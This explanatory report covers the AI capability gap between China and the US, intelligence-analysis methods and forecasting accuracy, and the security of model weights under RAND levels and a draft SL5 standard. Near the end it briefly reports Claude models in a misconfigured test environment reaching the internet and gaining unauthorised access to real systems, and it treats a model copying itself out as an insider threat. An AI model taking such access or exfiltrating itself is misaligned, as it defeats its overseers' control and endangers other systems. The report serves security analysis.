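| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's May figure compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. It approximates the gap between China and the United States only because the best open models have mostly been Chinese. UK AISI's figure shows the gap narrowing, since its tests had put it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But by late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at up to nine months and cited an index from the testing firm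 Artificial Analysis, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. The firm had recently changed the index in ways that slightly lowered Chinese scores.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

It finds the values that best fit the test results, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

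To convert points into months, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with a similar score, in this case GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. This gap measures how long ago American companies were at DeepSeek's level, not how long DeepSeek will take to reach today's American level. The time DeepSeek needs to catch up depends on its chips and on how fast both sides improve.

### Why the scores can mislead

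On DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks, V4 Pro trailed the American models by about two months instead of eight. This may be because developers can tune a model for public tests, and the answers may end up in its training data. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but they scored 44 and 78 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Private tests are therefore more trustworthy, although outsiders can't check what is in CAISI's.

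A small percentage difference on an easy test can also hide a large difference in ability. In October Bloomberg Intelligence said that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The figure came from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. The state newspaper China Daily gave the same figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record. A 3 percent difference in scores is consistent with a gap of several months. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, and a test that both models nearly complete can't measure how much more the better one could do.

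How advanced Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looks depends heavily on the task tested. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported on 18 July that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, and mentioned its success in a test of building web pages. Five days later, the British and American governments' AI institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The institutes called the results preliminary because they had used few benchmarks. Newer models pushed Kimi K3 from third in the world for general intelligence in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology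 gap with US* (2026).

American agencies accuse Moonshot of distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain part of Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A distiller can copy only the answers a provider is willing to give, and American companies block much of this kind of hacking on their public models. A distilled model could therefore look equal on everyday work but fall behind on tasks the provider refuses. But evidence of distillation can lead analysts to underestimate a laboratory, because skilled researchers may copy simply to save money. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, so the next Chinese models should better show what their developers can do without it.

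Testers may also underestimate models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects that CAISI and Epoch run programming tests with very simple software, while developers train their models to work inside elaborate coding tools. UK AISI likewise thinks its own setup slightly underrated the open models. An intelligence service with good engineers could get better performance from the same weights.

Unreleased models also distort the comparison, because evaluators measure from release dates. Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies hold a finished model for four months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. A measured gap of six months would then be a real gap of nine. If Chinese companies held their models longer than American companies did, the real gap would be smaller than the measured one.

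### From a good model to a military capability

In 2026 CNAS published *Red Lines*, a report on the dangers of advanced Chinese AI. According to a translation on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), CNAS put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones and judged them capable of supporting intelligence analysis and operational planning. CNAS said power consumption and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. The Chinese editors told readers to treat the report as a guide to American thinking rather than objective fact. No public source gives a reliable count of the Chinese units that use such models.

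A navy that wants AI to find enemy submarines needs recordings from its own sensors, which no public dataset contains, and people who can label them correctly. The model has to run on a ship's limited power supply or over a link that survives jamming. Crews have to learn when to distrust it, and commanders have to change their procedures so that somebody acts on a warning. These steps can take years, so a lag of six months in the underlying model may hardly matter.

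Even test results for hacking ability, which transfers to real operations more directly, need careful interpretation. Kimi K3 completed one of its ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a state team that relied on the model against a well-guarded AI developer might be caught quickly.

Repeat orders, maintenance contracts, or training courses for ordinary soldiers would be better evidence that the Chinese army has adopted an AI system than its published requests and contracts. So would articles in which officers complain about the system's faults, since people seldom complain in detail about equipment they have never used.

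Intelligence services can probably adopt AI sooner than armies. Their analysts work at desks with a reliable power supply, and much of the work is translating and sorting text, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. They also don't depend on their own country's laboratories, since any service can download an open model and run it in private, and outsiders would see very little of this.

### What would reveal a hidden state programme?

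The illustrative cluster of 20,000 chips would be easy to hide. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw 30 megawatts, no more than many ordinary industrial sites use. To match Grok 4 in 90 days, a laboratory would need about 230,000 such chips and 345 megawatts. A site of that size would be visible in satellite images, but the images would not show who was using it.

Counting chips would not expose the larger programme either. Its 230,000 chips are equal to about 190,000 H100s, while the best public estimate of China's total, from ChinaTalk, has a range that spans three million. A secret project on the scale of Grok 4 would therefore be well within the margin of error.

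Analysts would therefore have to look for other signs. Well-known researchers might stop publishing and leave their companies without announcing new jobs. A very large data centre might open with no visible customers. State hackers might start using attacks that no released Chinese model can produce. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, but several involving the same place or group of people would be hard to dismiss.

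A shortage of chips at commercial laboratories could be another sign that a government is secretly taking chips for its own project. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Tighter American controls on renting chips abroad could also explain the shortage, in which case companies that rented Nvidia chips overseas should suffer most. If companies that buy Huawei's chips in China also ran short while Huawei's output was rising, a government project would be a more likely explanation.

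## How do intelligence analysts reach a judgement, and how often are they right?

Most signs of a theft or a hidden AI programme have several possible explanations, so intelligence services teach analysts procedures for weighing weak evidence. The American procedures are the best documented in public, but researchers have tested only some of them. The most useful tests come from Canada, Britain and a tournament for volunteers.

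### Grading sources

Many Western services give each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F if the analyst can't judge. The number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 if the analyst can't judge. Analysts rate the two separately because a reliable source may pass on a rumour, and a known liar may hand over a genuine document. An engineer with a good record who repeats canteen gossip about a rival's new chip might be rated B4. A grade of 1 means little if the confirming report originally came from the same person.

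The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive tells analysts to describe whatever affects a source's credibility, including access, motive, expertise, the age of the information and possible deception. They must also separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions, and say how their conclusions would change if an important assumption proved wrong.

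### Words for probability

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at about 30 percent. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant that the odds were not too good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

Directive 203 is meant to prevent such misunderstandings by attaching percentages to two sets of words.

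| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Unlikely" can therefore mean a probability only a little below one half, which may surprise a reader who takes it as reassurance. Other countries use different ranges, and on Britain's official scale "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent.

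Analysts may not follow the scale closely. A former practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework, because analysts find plain words like "likely" more effective than specific percentages. The same writer uses "quite unlikely" for anything under 30 percent, which matches no term on the scale.

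An analyst's confidence in a judgement is separate from the probability she assigns. She can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. She might also give a 50 percent chance that a minister she knows nothing about will resign, but with low confidence, since one good report could change her estimate. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

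The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was among those that used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. Congress demanded improvements in 2004, and the 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to explain the basis for their confidence.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from clinging to their first idea. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and sets aside items that fit all of them equally well. She then adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the explanation whose total is closest to zero. She also checks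 whether the result depends on a few doubtful items and lists future events that would change it.

In the invented case of the developer that lost 40 gigabytes over eleven nights, the table would show that the hour of the transfers is poor evidence, because thefts and backup jobs both tend to happen at night.

Counting only the negative ratings can give odd results. Suppose a state operation fits four clues very well and conflicts strongly with a fifth, while crime fits none of them particularly well and conflicts mildly with one. ACH favours crime, which scores −1 against −2 for the state operation, because the four good matches don't affect the score. The method also leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with.

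### A worked example with invented figures

Bayes' rule uses both kinds of information that ACH leaves out. The analyst first gives each explanation a prior, its probability before she examines the evidence. She multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. She then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the explanation's updated probability.

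Suppose the analyst expects 5 percent of the anomalous transfers a developer might see to be state operations, 15 percent to be crime and 80 percent to be harmless errors. She then looks at the evidence, which is a slow transfer of training code to an address nobody recognises.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State operation | 5% | 0.6 | 0.030 | 26% |
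| Crime | 15% | 0.3 | 0.045 | 39% |
| Harmless error | 80% | 0.05 | 0.040 | 35% |

The products add up to 0.115, so the probability of a state operation is 0.030 ÷ 0.115, or about 26 percent. The probabilities of a state operation, crime and a harmless error all fall between 20 and 45 percent, which is the directive's range for "unlikely". A report that gave only the words would therefore call all three explanations unlikely, and its reader would not know what to conclude. It would help to add that hostile action of some kind is "likely", at 65 percent.

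Her report might read: "A state operation is unlikely (about 26 percent). Confidence in this judgement is low, because the starting probabilities are based on few past cases."

An unlikely cause can still justify action if ignoring it would be expensive. Suppose that rebuilding the affected systems costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of further losses if a state is responsible. Leaving aside any benefit against criminals, rebuilding is worthwhile if

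*p* × $10 million > $1 million,

where *p* is the probability of a state operation. The threshold is 10 percent. The developer would have been wrong to rebuild at the prior of 5 percent but is right to do so at 26 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If state operations account for 1 percent of anomalous transfers instead of 5 percent, and harmless errors for 84 percent, the probability of a state operation falls to about 6 percent and rebuilding is no longer worthwhile. Counting the same evidence twice makes the probability too high. If the analyst treats "slow" and "spread over eleven nights" as independent clues, each with the likelihoods in the table, it rises to 54 percent, although the two phrases describe one fact.

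### Indicators and warning

An indicator is an event that analysts choose in advance because it would make one explanation more probable than another. The analyst in the invented case might watch for a stranger who poses as a recruiter and approaches an engineer with access to the server. Suppose the chance of this in the next three months is 50 percent after a state operation, 10 percent after a crime and 2 percent after a harmless error. If it happens, her estimate that a state was responsible rises from 26 percent to 74 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 16 percent, which is "very unlikely" but still above the threshold for rebuilding.

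Writing the list of indicators beforehand makes it harder for analysts to decide later that whatever happened was suspicious. ODNI tells analysts to include such indicators in their reports where appropriate.

Warning means telling the people in charge early enough for them to act. A warning team that waits for strong evidence will miss some attacks or report them too late, but acting on weak evidence will raise more false alarms, and after several of those, managers may ignore the next warning. No method removes this trade-off, so the team can only set its threshold by comparing the harm from a missed attack with the harm from a false alarm, as in the calculation above.

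### Net assessment

Net assessment compares two sides' strengths and strategies over time, including how each reacts to the other. Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. He argued that American bombers were useful partly because they led the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences along its long borders, a benefit that a count of bombers would not show.

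Estimates of a rival's chips and models are one input to a net assessment of AI. The analyst would also ask whether a shortage of chips makes theft more or less attractive to the rival, how fast developers are improving their security, and whether an intelligence service would have to spend more to evade new monitoring than the developer spends to install it. The accuracy of such work is hard to score because analysts are describing a competition and seldom predict that an event will happen by a given date.

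### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

The best public evidence comes from the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts working on the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10, and two outside experts established what had happened. In 94 percent of the forecasts, the analysts had rated an event that happened as more likely than not, or an event that didn't happen as less likely than not.

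That percentage treats a forecast of 60 percent the same as one of 90 percent. The Brier score accounts for the difference by averaging the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The Canadians scored 0.074. Somebody who gave the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240.

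The analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that their forecasts became more accurate after a correction that pushed them towards 0 or 100 percent:

*t* = *f*ᵃ ÷ (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ),

where *f* is the original probability, *t* is the corrected one and *a* is 2.2. It turns 75 percent into about 92 percent. The average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts first, because it would make an overconfident team worse.

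The 94 percent figure needs some qualification. Mandel and Barnes started with 2,315 unconditional forecasts and dropped about a third, mostly because they were too vague to be given a numerical probability or because the outcome was ambiguous. When they scored most of the dropped forecasts on cautious assumptions, the results were still good. But some questions were probably easy, such as whether two countries would go to war in the next six months.

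The study also left out every judgement that explained an event instead of predicting one, about a quarter of the 3,881 judgements in the reports. A judgement about who took the 40 gigabytes would explain an event, so the Canadian record is weak evidence of how well analysts would make it.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. They again found that the forecasts had good accuracy but were too cautious. We don't know whether other services do as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. A unit that agrees to be tracked may be better than average.

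### Does training in competing hypotheses help?

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a controlled test of ACH with 50 British intelligence analysts. Twenty-five, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the method before the test, and the other 25 took it afterwards. In the test, each analyst had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues and the size of each tribe.

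Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group. Only three trained analysts used the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 untrained ones. This weakness is to be expected, because the method taught to the trained analysts doesn't take prior probabilities into account.

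The training had some benefits. Twenty trained analysts considered which clues were most useful, compared with eight of those without the training, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one. But only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, and the trained group rated the clues less consistently than the untrained group.

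Many analysts also gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100 percent, as they should have, because the four tribes covered every possibility. The totals averaged 177 percent in the trained group and 154 percent in the other. Scaling each analyst's figures to total 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, although much of that came from smoothing out extreme answers, and averaging random numbers had a similar effect.

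The study tested only fifty people, most of them new to the job, which is too few to establish whether Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) works. Real cases are also less clear-cut than the test problem, and Dhami and colleagues doubt that a method that didn't help there would do better with missing or deceptive evidence. A written table may still help a team see where its members disagree, but they found little evidence for that either. ACH seems more useful as a checklist than as a way of calculating an answer.

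### What the forecasting tournament found

The Good Judgment Project, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania, competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in the first year, and 199 questions closed over the two years. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training covered base rates (how often similar events have happened before), averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence.

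The tournament scored forecasts on a Brier scale from 0 to 2, twice the range of the Canadian scale. These are the average scores for forecasts from the second year.

| Group | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| "Superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.07 |

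The superforecasters were the top 2 percent of forecasters from the first year, whom the researchers then put in elite teams. Their success didn't fade in the second year, as it would have if it had been luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined what predicted accuracy among 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts. The better forecasters tended to be more open-minded, took longer over their answers and updated them more often.

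Training had a modest effect. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour's instruction improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over the untrained group in each of four years. The project also used algorithms to combine individual forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues' *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* lists this aggregation as one of five reasons for the team's success, alongside finding talented people, training, teams and elite teams. Combining forecasts works partly because people's independent errors cancel out. If several people reach 70 percent from different evidence, the right combined figure may be higher than 70, because each lacks evidence that the others have.

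*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) disputes the benefits of training and teams. Participants could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have scored well by picking easy questions or waiting until the outcome was nearly certain. When Hauenstein and colleagues controlled for this, the benefits shrank, disappeared or reversed. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing well is part of forecasting skill. She has proposed a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

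Her reply is reasonable for a tournament but weaker for an intelligence service, where a minister may want an answer today to a question the analyst would rather avoid. Until somebody runs the experiment, selecting people with good records and combining several independent estimates have stronger support than any particular training course. Basic probability training is still worth an hour.

### Four historical errors

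The "missile gap" arose from confusing capability with intent. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts knew little about how many long-range missiles it was deploying, so they relied heavily on how many its factories could build. In June 1961 their main estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, thought there were more, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. By September, analysts had used satellite photographs and other new information to lower the estimate to 10 to 25, and the true number was probably lower. The Soviet Union could have built more of its clumsy first model but had decided to wait for a better one.

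Wartime fears of a German atomic bomb illustrate mirror-imaging. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build a bomb assumed that Germany would pursue one as hard as they did. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the scientists who continued the work never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. American investigators found convincing evidence of this only in November 1944, in papers at Strasbourg. Starting the Manhattan Project was still a sensible precaution, since even a small chance of a German monopoly was intolerable. But the Allies should have set up a dedicated mission to investigate the German program before late 1943.

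The error over Iraq's weapons in 2002 came largely from poor checking of sources. That October, a US intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Its claim about mobile biological laboratories relied mainly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and CIA analysts could not question. Iraq denied having such weapons, but it had deceived inspectors before, so analysts treated both its denials and the lack of evidence as signs of concealment. After the invasion, investigators found some old munitions but no stockpiles. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

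Analysts made the opposite mistake about Soviet biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian work. When anthrax leaked from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. American intelligence suspected a violation but greatly underestimated the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Its scale became clearer after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

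An analyst has to estimate how likely evidence of a programme would have been to surface if the programme existed. Without that estimate, she might demand firm proof because of Iraq and miss the next Biopreparat, or treat missing proof as suspicious because of Biopreparat and repeat the error over Iraq.

### What may not carry over to AI

The Canadian analysts mostly forecast events less than a year ahead, in regions that some of them had studied for many years. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average and had answers that anyone could check. Someone who estimates the chance that a state will steal a particular developer's model weights this year may never learn whether she was right, because a successful theft might never become known.

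With so few precedents, it is also hard to choose a prior. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten developers have each operated for four years without a publicly known state theft of weights. If every theft became public, a rate of 7 percent per developer per year would produce that record only about one time in 20, so higher rates would look implausible. If only one theft in five became public, only rates above 36 percent would look implausible.

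AI also changes fast enough to make good estimates obsolete. An analyst who estimated in June 2026 how many organisations a small gang could attack at once would have had to reconsider when the hacking tool Artex appeared in July. Experience normally makes analysts better, and in the Canadian study senior analysts outperformed junior ones. But ten years spent watching criminals who worked by hand may be less useful, or even misleading, once criminals use AI agents. AI estimates need a review date, probably an earlier one than estimates of tank production do.

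Poor feedback is the easiest of these problems to reduce. An AI developer probably sees many anomalous transfers a year, and its engineers will eventually explain most of them. If its analysts write down a probability for each explanation before the answer is known, the developer can score those estimates and replace the invented prior of 80 percent for harmless errors with a figure from its own cases. The prior for state operations will stay uncertain for longer, because the unexplained cases may include the state operations that matter most.

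## How does a threat assessment become protection?

A threat assessment leads to protection only when somebody with a budget decides what to protect, against whom, and how much inconvenience to accept. RAND's framework for algorithmic insights lists the security measures an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular insight from an attacker of a particular capability. Whether those measures are worthwhile depends on how much damage a theft would do, how much the measures would slow research, and who would suffer if they failed.

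Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is considering measures that cost $3 billion over five years, mostly through slower research. They would cut the chance that a state steals its weights in that time from 20 percent to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the measures save it

(0.20 − 0.05) × $10 billion = $1.5 billion,

which is half their price. But a stolen model could also harm people outside the company, for instance if the thief uses it to attack hospitals. If that harm comes to another $30 billion, the total saving is $6 billion, twice the price. The managers might still refuse, because the company would pay the whole cost and receive a quarter of the benefit.

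This is the main argument for making some protection compulsory or having governments pay for it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Gupta reports.

The 20 percent is the weakest number in the calculation because there are too few precedents to estimate it well. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, rely less on this kind of estimate. They design an AI data centre's security against a state around the losses its owner can't accept, rather than starting with a list of threats and adding technical controls. A designer who wants to stop a complete copy of the weights from leaving the building can restrict outgoing data without knowing which country might want it, but she still needs some estimate of the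 attacker to decide how much to spend.

Somebody also has to accept the risk that remains. In US government agencies, a named official formally accepts it before a system goes into use. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns approval of a secure facility to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. That person may face pressure from colleagues who want to start training, and people outside the company who share the risk have no say in the decision.

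### Where developers stand

The two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a leading state's hackers. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who spoke on the record, said the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. According to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of the story, she is now research director at IAPS, a policy institute that argues for stronger AI security. Her job gives her relevant knowledge but also a stake in that argument.

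Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. It has also objected that RAND had no access to its systems. It did not claim in either reply that it could stop a leading state.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the security of its model weights as well as the dangers of its models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together new zero-days, and said that no frontier developer could yet do so.

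Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that differs from RAND's SL3. RAND's level is supposed to protect against insiders, and Anthropic's leaves out sophisticated ones, which fits Rosen's view that the company falls slightly short. However, the report describes what Anthropic meant to defend against, and the protections could perform worse than intended.

Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to model weights, hardware security keys and a list of the only programs allowed to run. It redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so readers can't tell whether the two-person rule, for example, has exceptions.

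An incident in April 2026 shows how an outsider can get access through a supplier. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the weights. But the contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, even though they were not an intelligence service.

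Anthropic expects weight security to get harder. It is adding computing sites run by providers whose security varies, and attackers are gaining from better AI faster than defenders are. Its stronger defences against distillation also give rivals more reason to steal weights, since they can no longer learn enough from a model's answers. A developer that closes one route should therefore reassess the others.

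OpenAI is harder to place on RAND's scale because the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, lists security controls but doesn't use RAND's levels. Readers therefore can't easily compare it with the newspaper's rating. Security practice across the industry has sometimes been quite informal. In the talk *Security*, the SL5 standard's lead author said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

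### What the SL5 standard asks for

The draft standard, published in March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues don't expect developers to work under all of these measures now, but want them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The standard is mainly meant for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, whose best model would earn more by doing research in-house than by answering customers. A model used this way needs fewer outside connections, so it is more practical to isolate.

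Under the standard, the developer would build a network with no connection to any outside network. This network would contain "weight enclaves", each in a single building, holding the only machines that can read the most sensitive weights. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively in the enclaves. They would have to test each program and have it cryptographically signed before it could run. They could run experiments more freely on the rest of the isolated network, including ones that AI models design.

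Hardware would also cap how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the thief. As an illustration with invented figures, take a model of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and a limit of 1 million bits a second. Copying the model out would take

16 trillion ÷ 1 million = 16 million seconds,

or about 185 days. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of ordinary answers a second. If the laboratory needed ten times as many, it would have to raise the limit, and the weights could then leave in under three weeks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

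A bandwidth cap protects small files much less than large ones. At 1 million bits a second, someone could steal the hypothetical developer's 40 gigabytes in under four days. The security of training code and research notes therefore depends on the wider network's isolation and on the people who use it.

The chips would have to protect the weights even from their host computers, which requires memory the host can't read, encrypted links between chips, and a way to detect tampering. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for some of this, and that chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Manufacturers must include these features before they finalise a design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask years earlier and can't get them by paying more for chips already on sale.

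The rooms would be windowless and soundproofed, with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks in the enclaves would weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. The company would recheck staff in the top tier every 13 months and those in the lowest every 18.

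### Costs and unproven parts

The draft describes these measures but doesn't show that the whole system would stop an OC5 operation. Besides doubts about private vetting, it raises the question of whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a leading state. If they can't, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, and training one model across several data centres might become impractical. According to the draft, nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned.

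Isolation can also fail through ordinary mistakes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a misconfigured test environment run by another firm let Claude models reach the internet and gain unauthorised access to real computer systems. This was not a state attack, and the environment was nothing like an SL5 facility, but people also have to set up an air gap correctly and maintain it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and much of what stops a spy should also help against such a model.

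The biggest drawback of stronger security may be lost time. Rosen told the Financial Times that it would slow the work of improving models and carry a real economic cost. If the restrictions made research 10 percent slower (an invented figure), a developer would fall about five weeks behind an unrestricted competitor each year. The security experts the newspaper consulted named competition, expense and too little government involvement as reasons for today's weak security. A rule for all American developers would remove the disadvantage among them, but they would still be at a disadvantage against a foreign company that ignores it.

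A developer doesn't have to protect everything at the same level. It could reserve enclaves for one or two models and leave older models and most of its engineers on ordinary systems. This lowers the cost, provided the developer recognises a dangerous model before copies of it have spread around the company.

Protecting a finished model is easier than protecting the research that produces the next one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that only run trained models. The design divides the system into parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that each of the most critical components does what its specification says and nothing else.

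RAND says that developers could build such centres today with proven technology, and that the centres would reach SL5. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The new claim covers a much narrower job, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access, so it doesn't show that a whole laboratory could reach the same level. RAND also recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. Proven parts can still fail in combination, and only testing a prototype against skilled attackers would show how well these work together.

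The restrictions limit who could use the centres. RAND suggests they would suit national security and emergency response, where a slightly old model that nobody can steal may be better than the newest one. A chatbot company that changes its software every week and serves millions of people couldn't work this way. The centres also wouldn't help if someone had already stolen the weights during training.

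### What governments know and companies don't

An intelligence service may learn from an intercepted call that a foreign service has chosen a particular developer as a target. The developer can't find this out by monitoring its own network. Governments also hold records of known intelligence officers, the results of security investigations, and details of attacks that victims never made public.

| Channel | What a company can gain | Main drawback |
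|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | Who is interested in the company, and in what | Most of its engineers can't attend |
| Staff with clearances | Regular access to secret warnings | They can't explain their reasons to colleagues |
| Joint public advisory | Technical traces and methods to look for | Attackers can read it too |
| Government assessment | An expert search for its weaknesses | The assessor learns the weaknesses |
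| Former officials as advisers | Experience of how services plan and recruit | Their knowledge ages, and they may have other interests |

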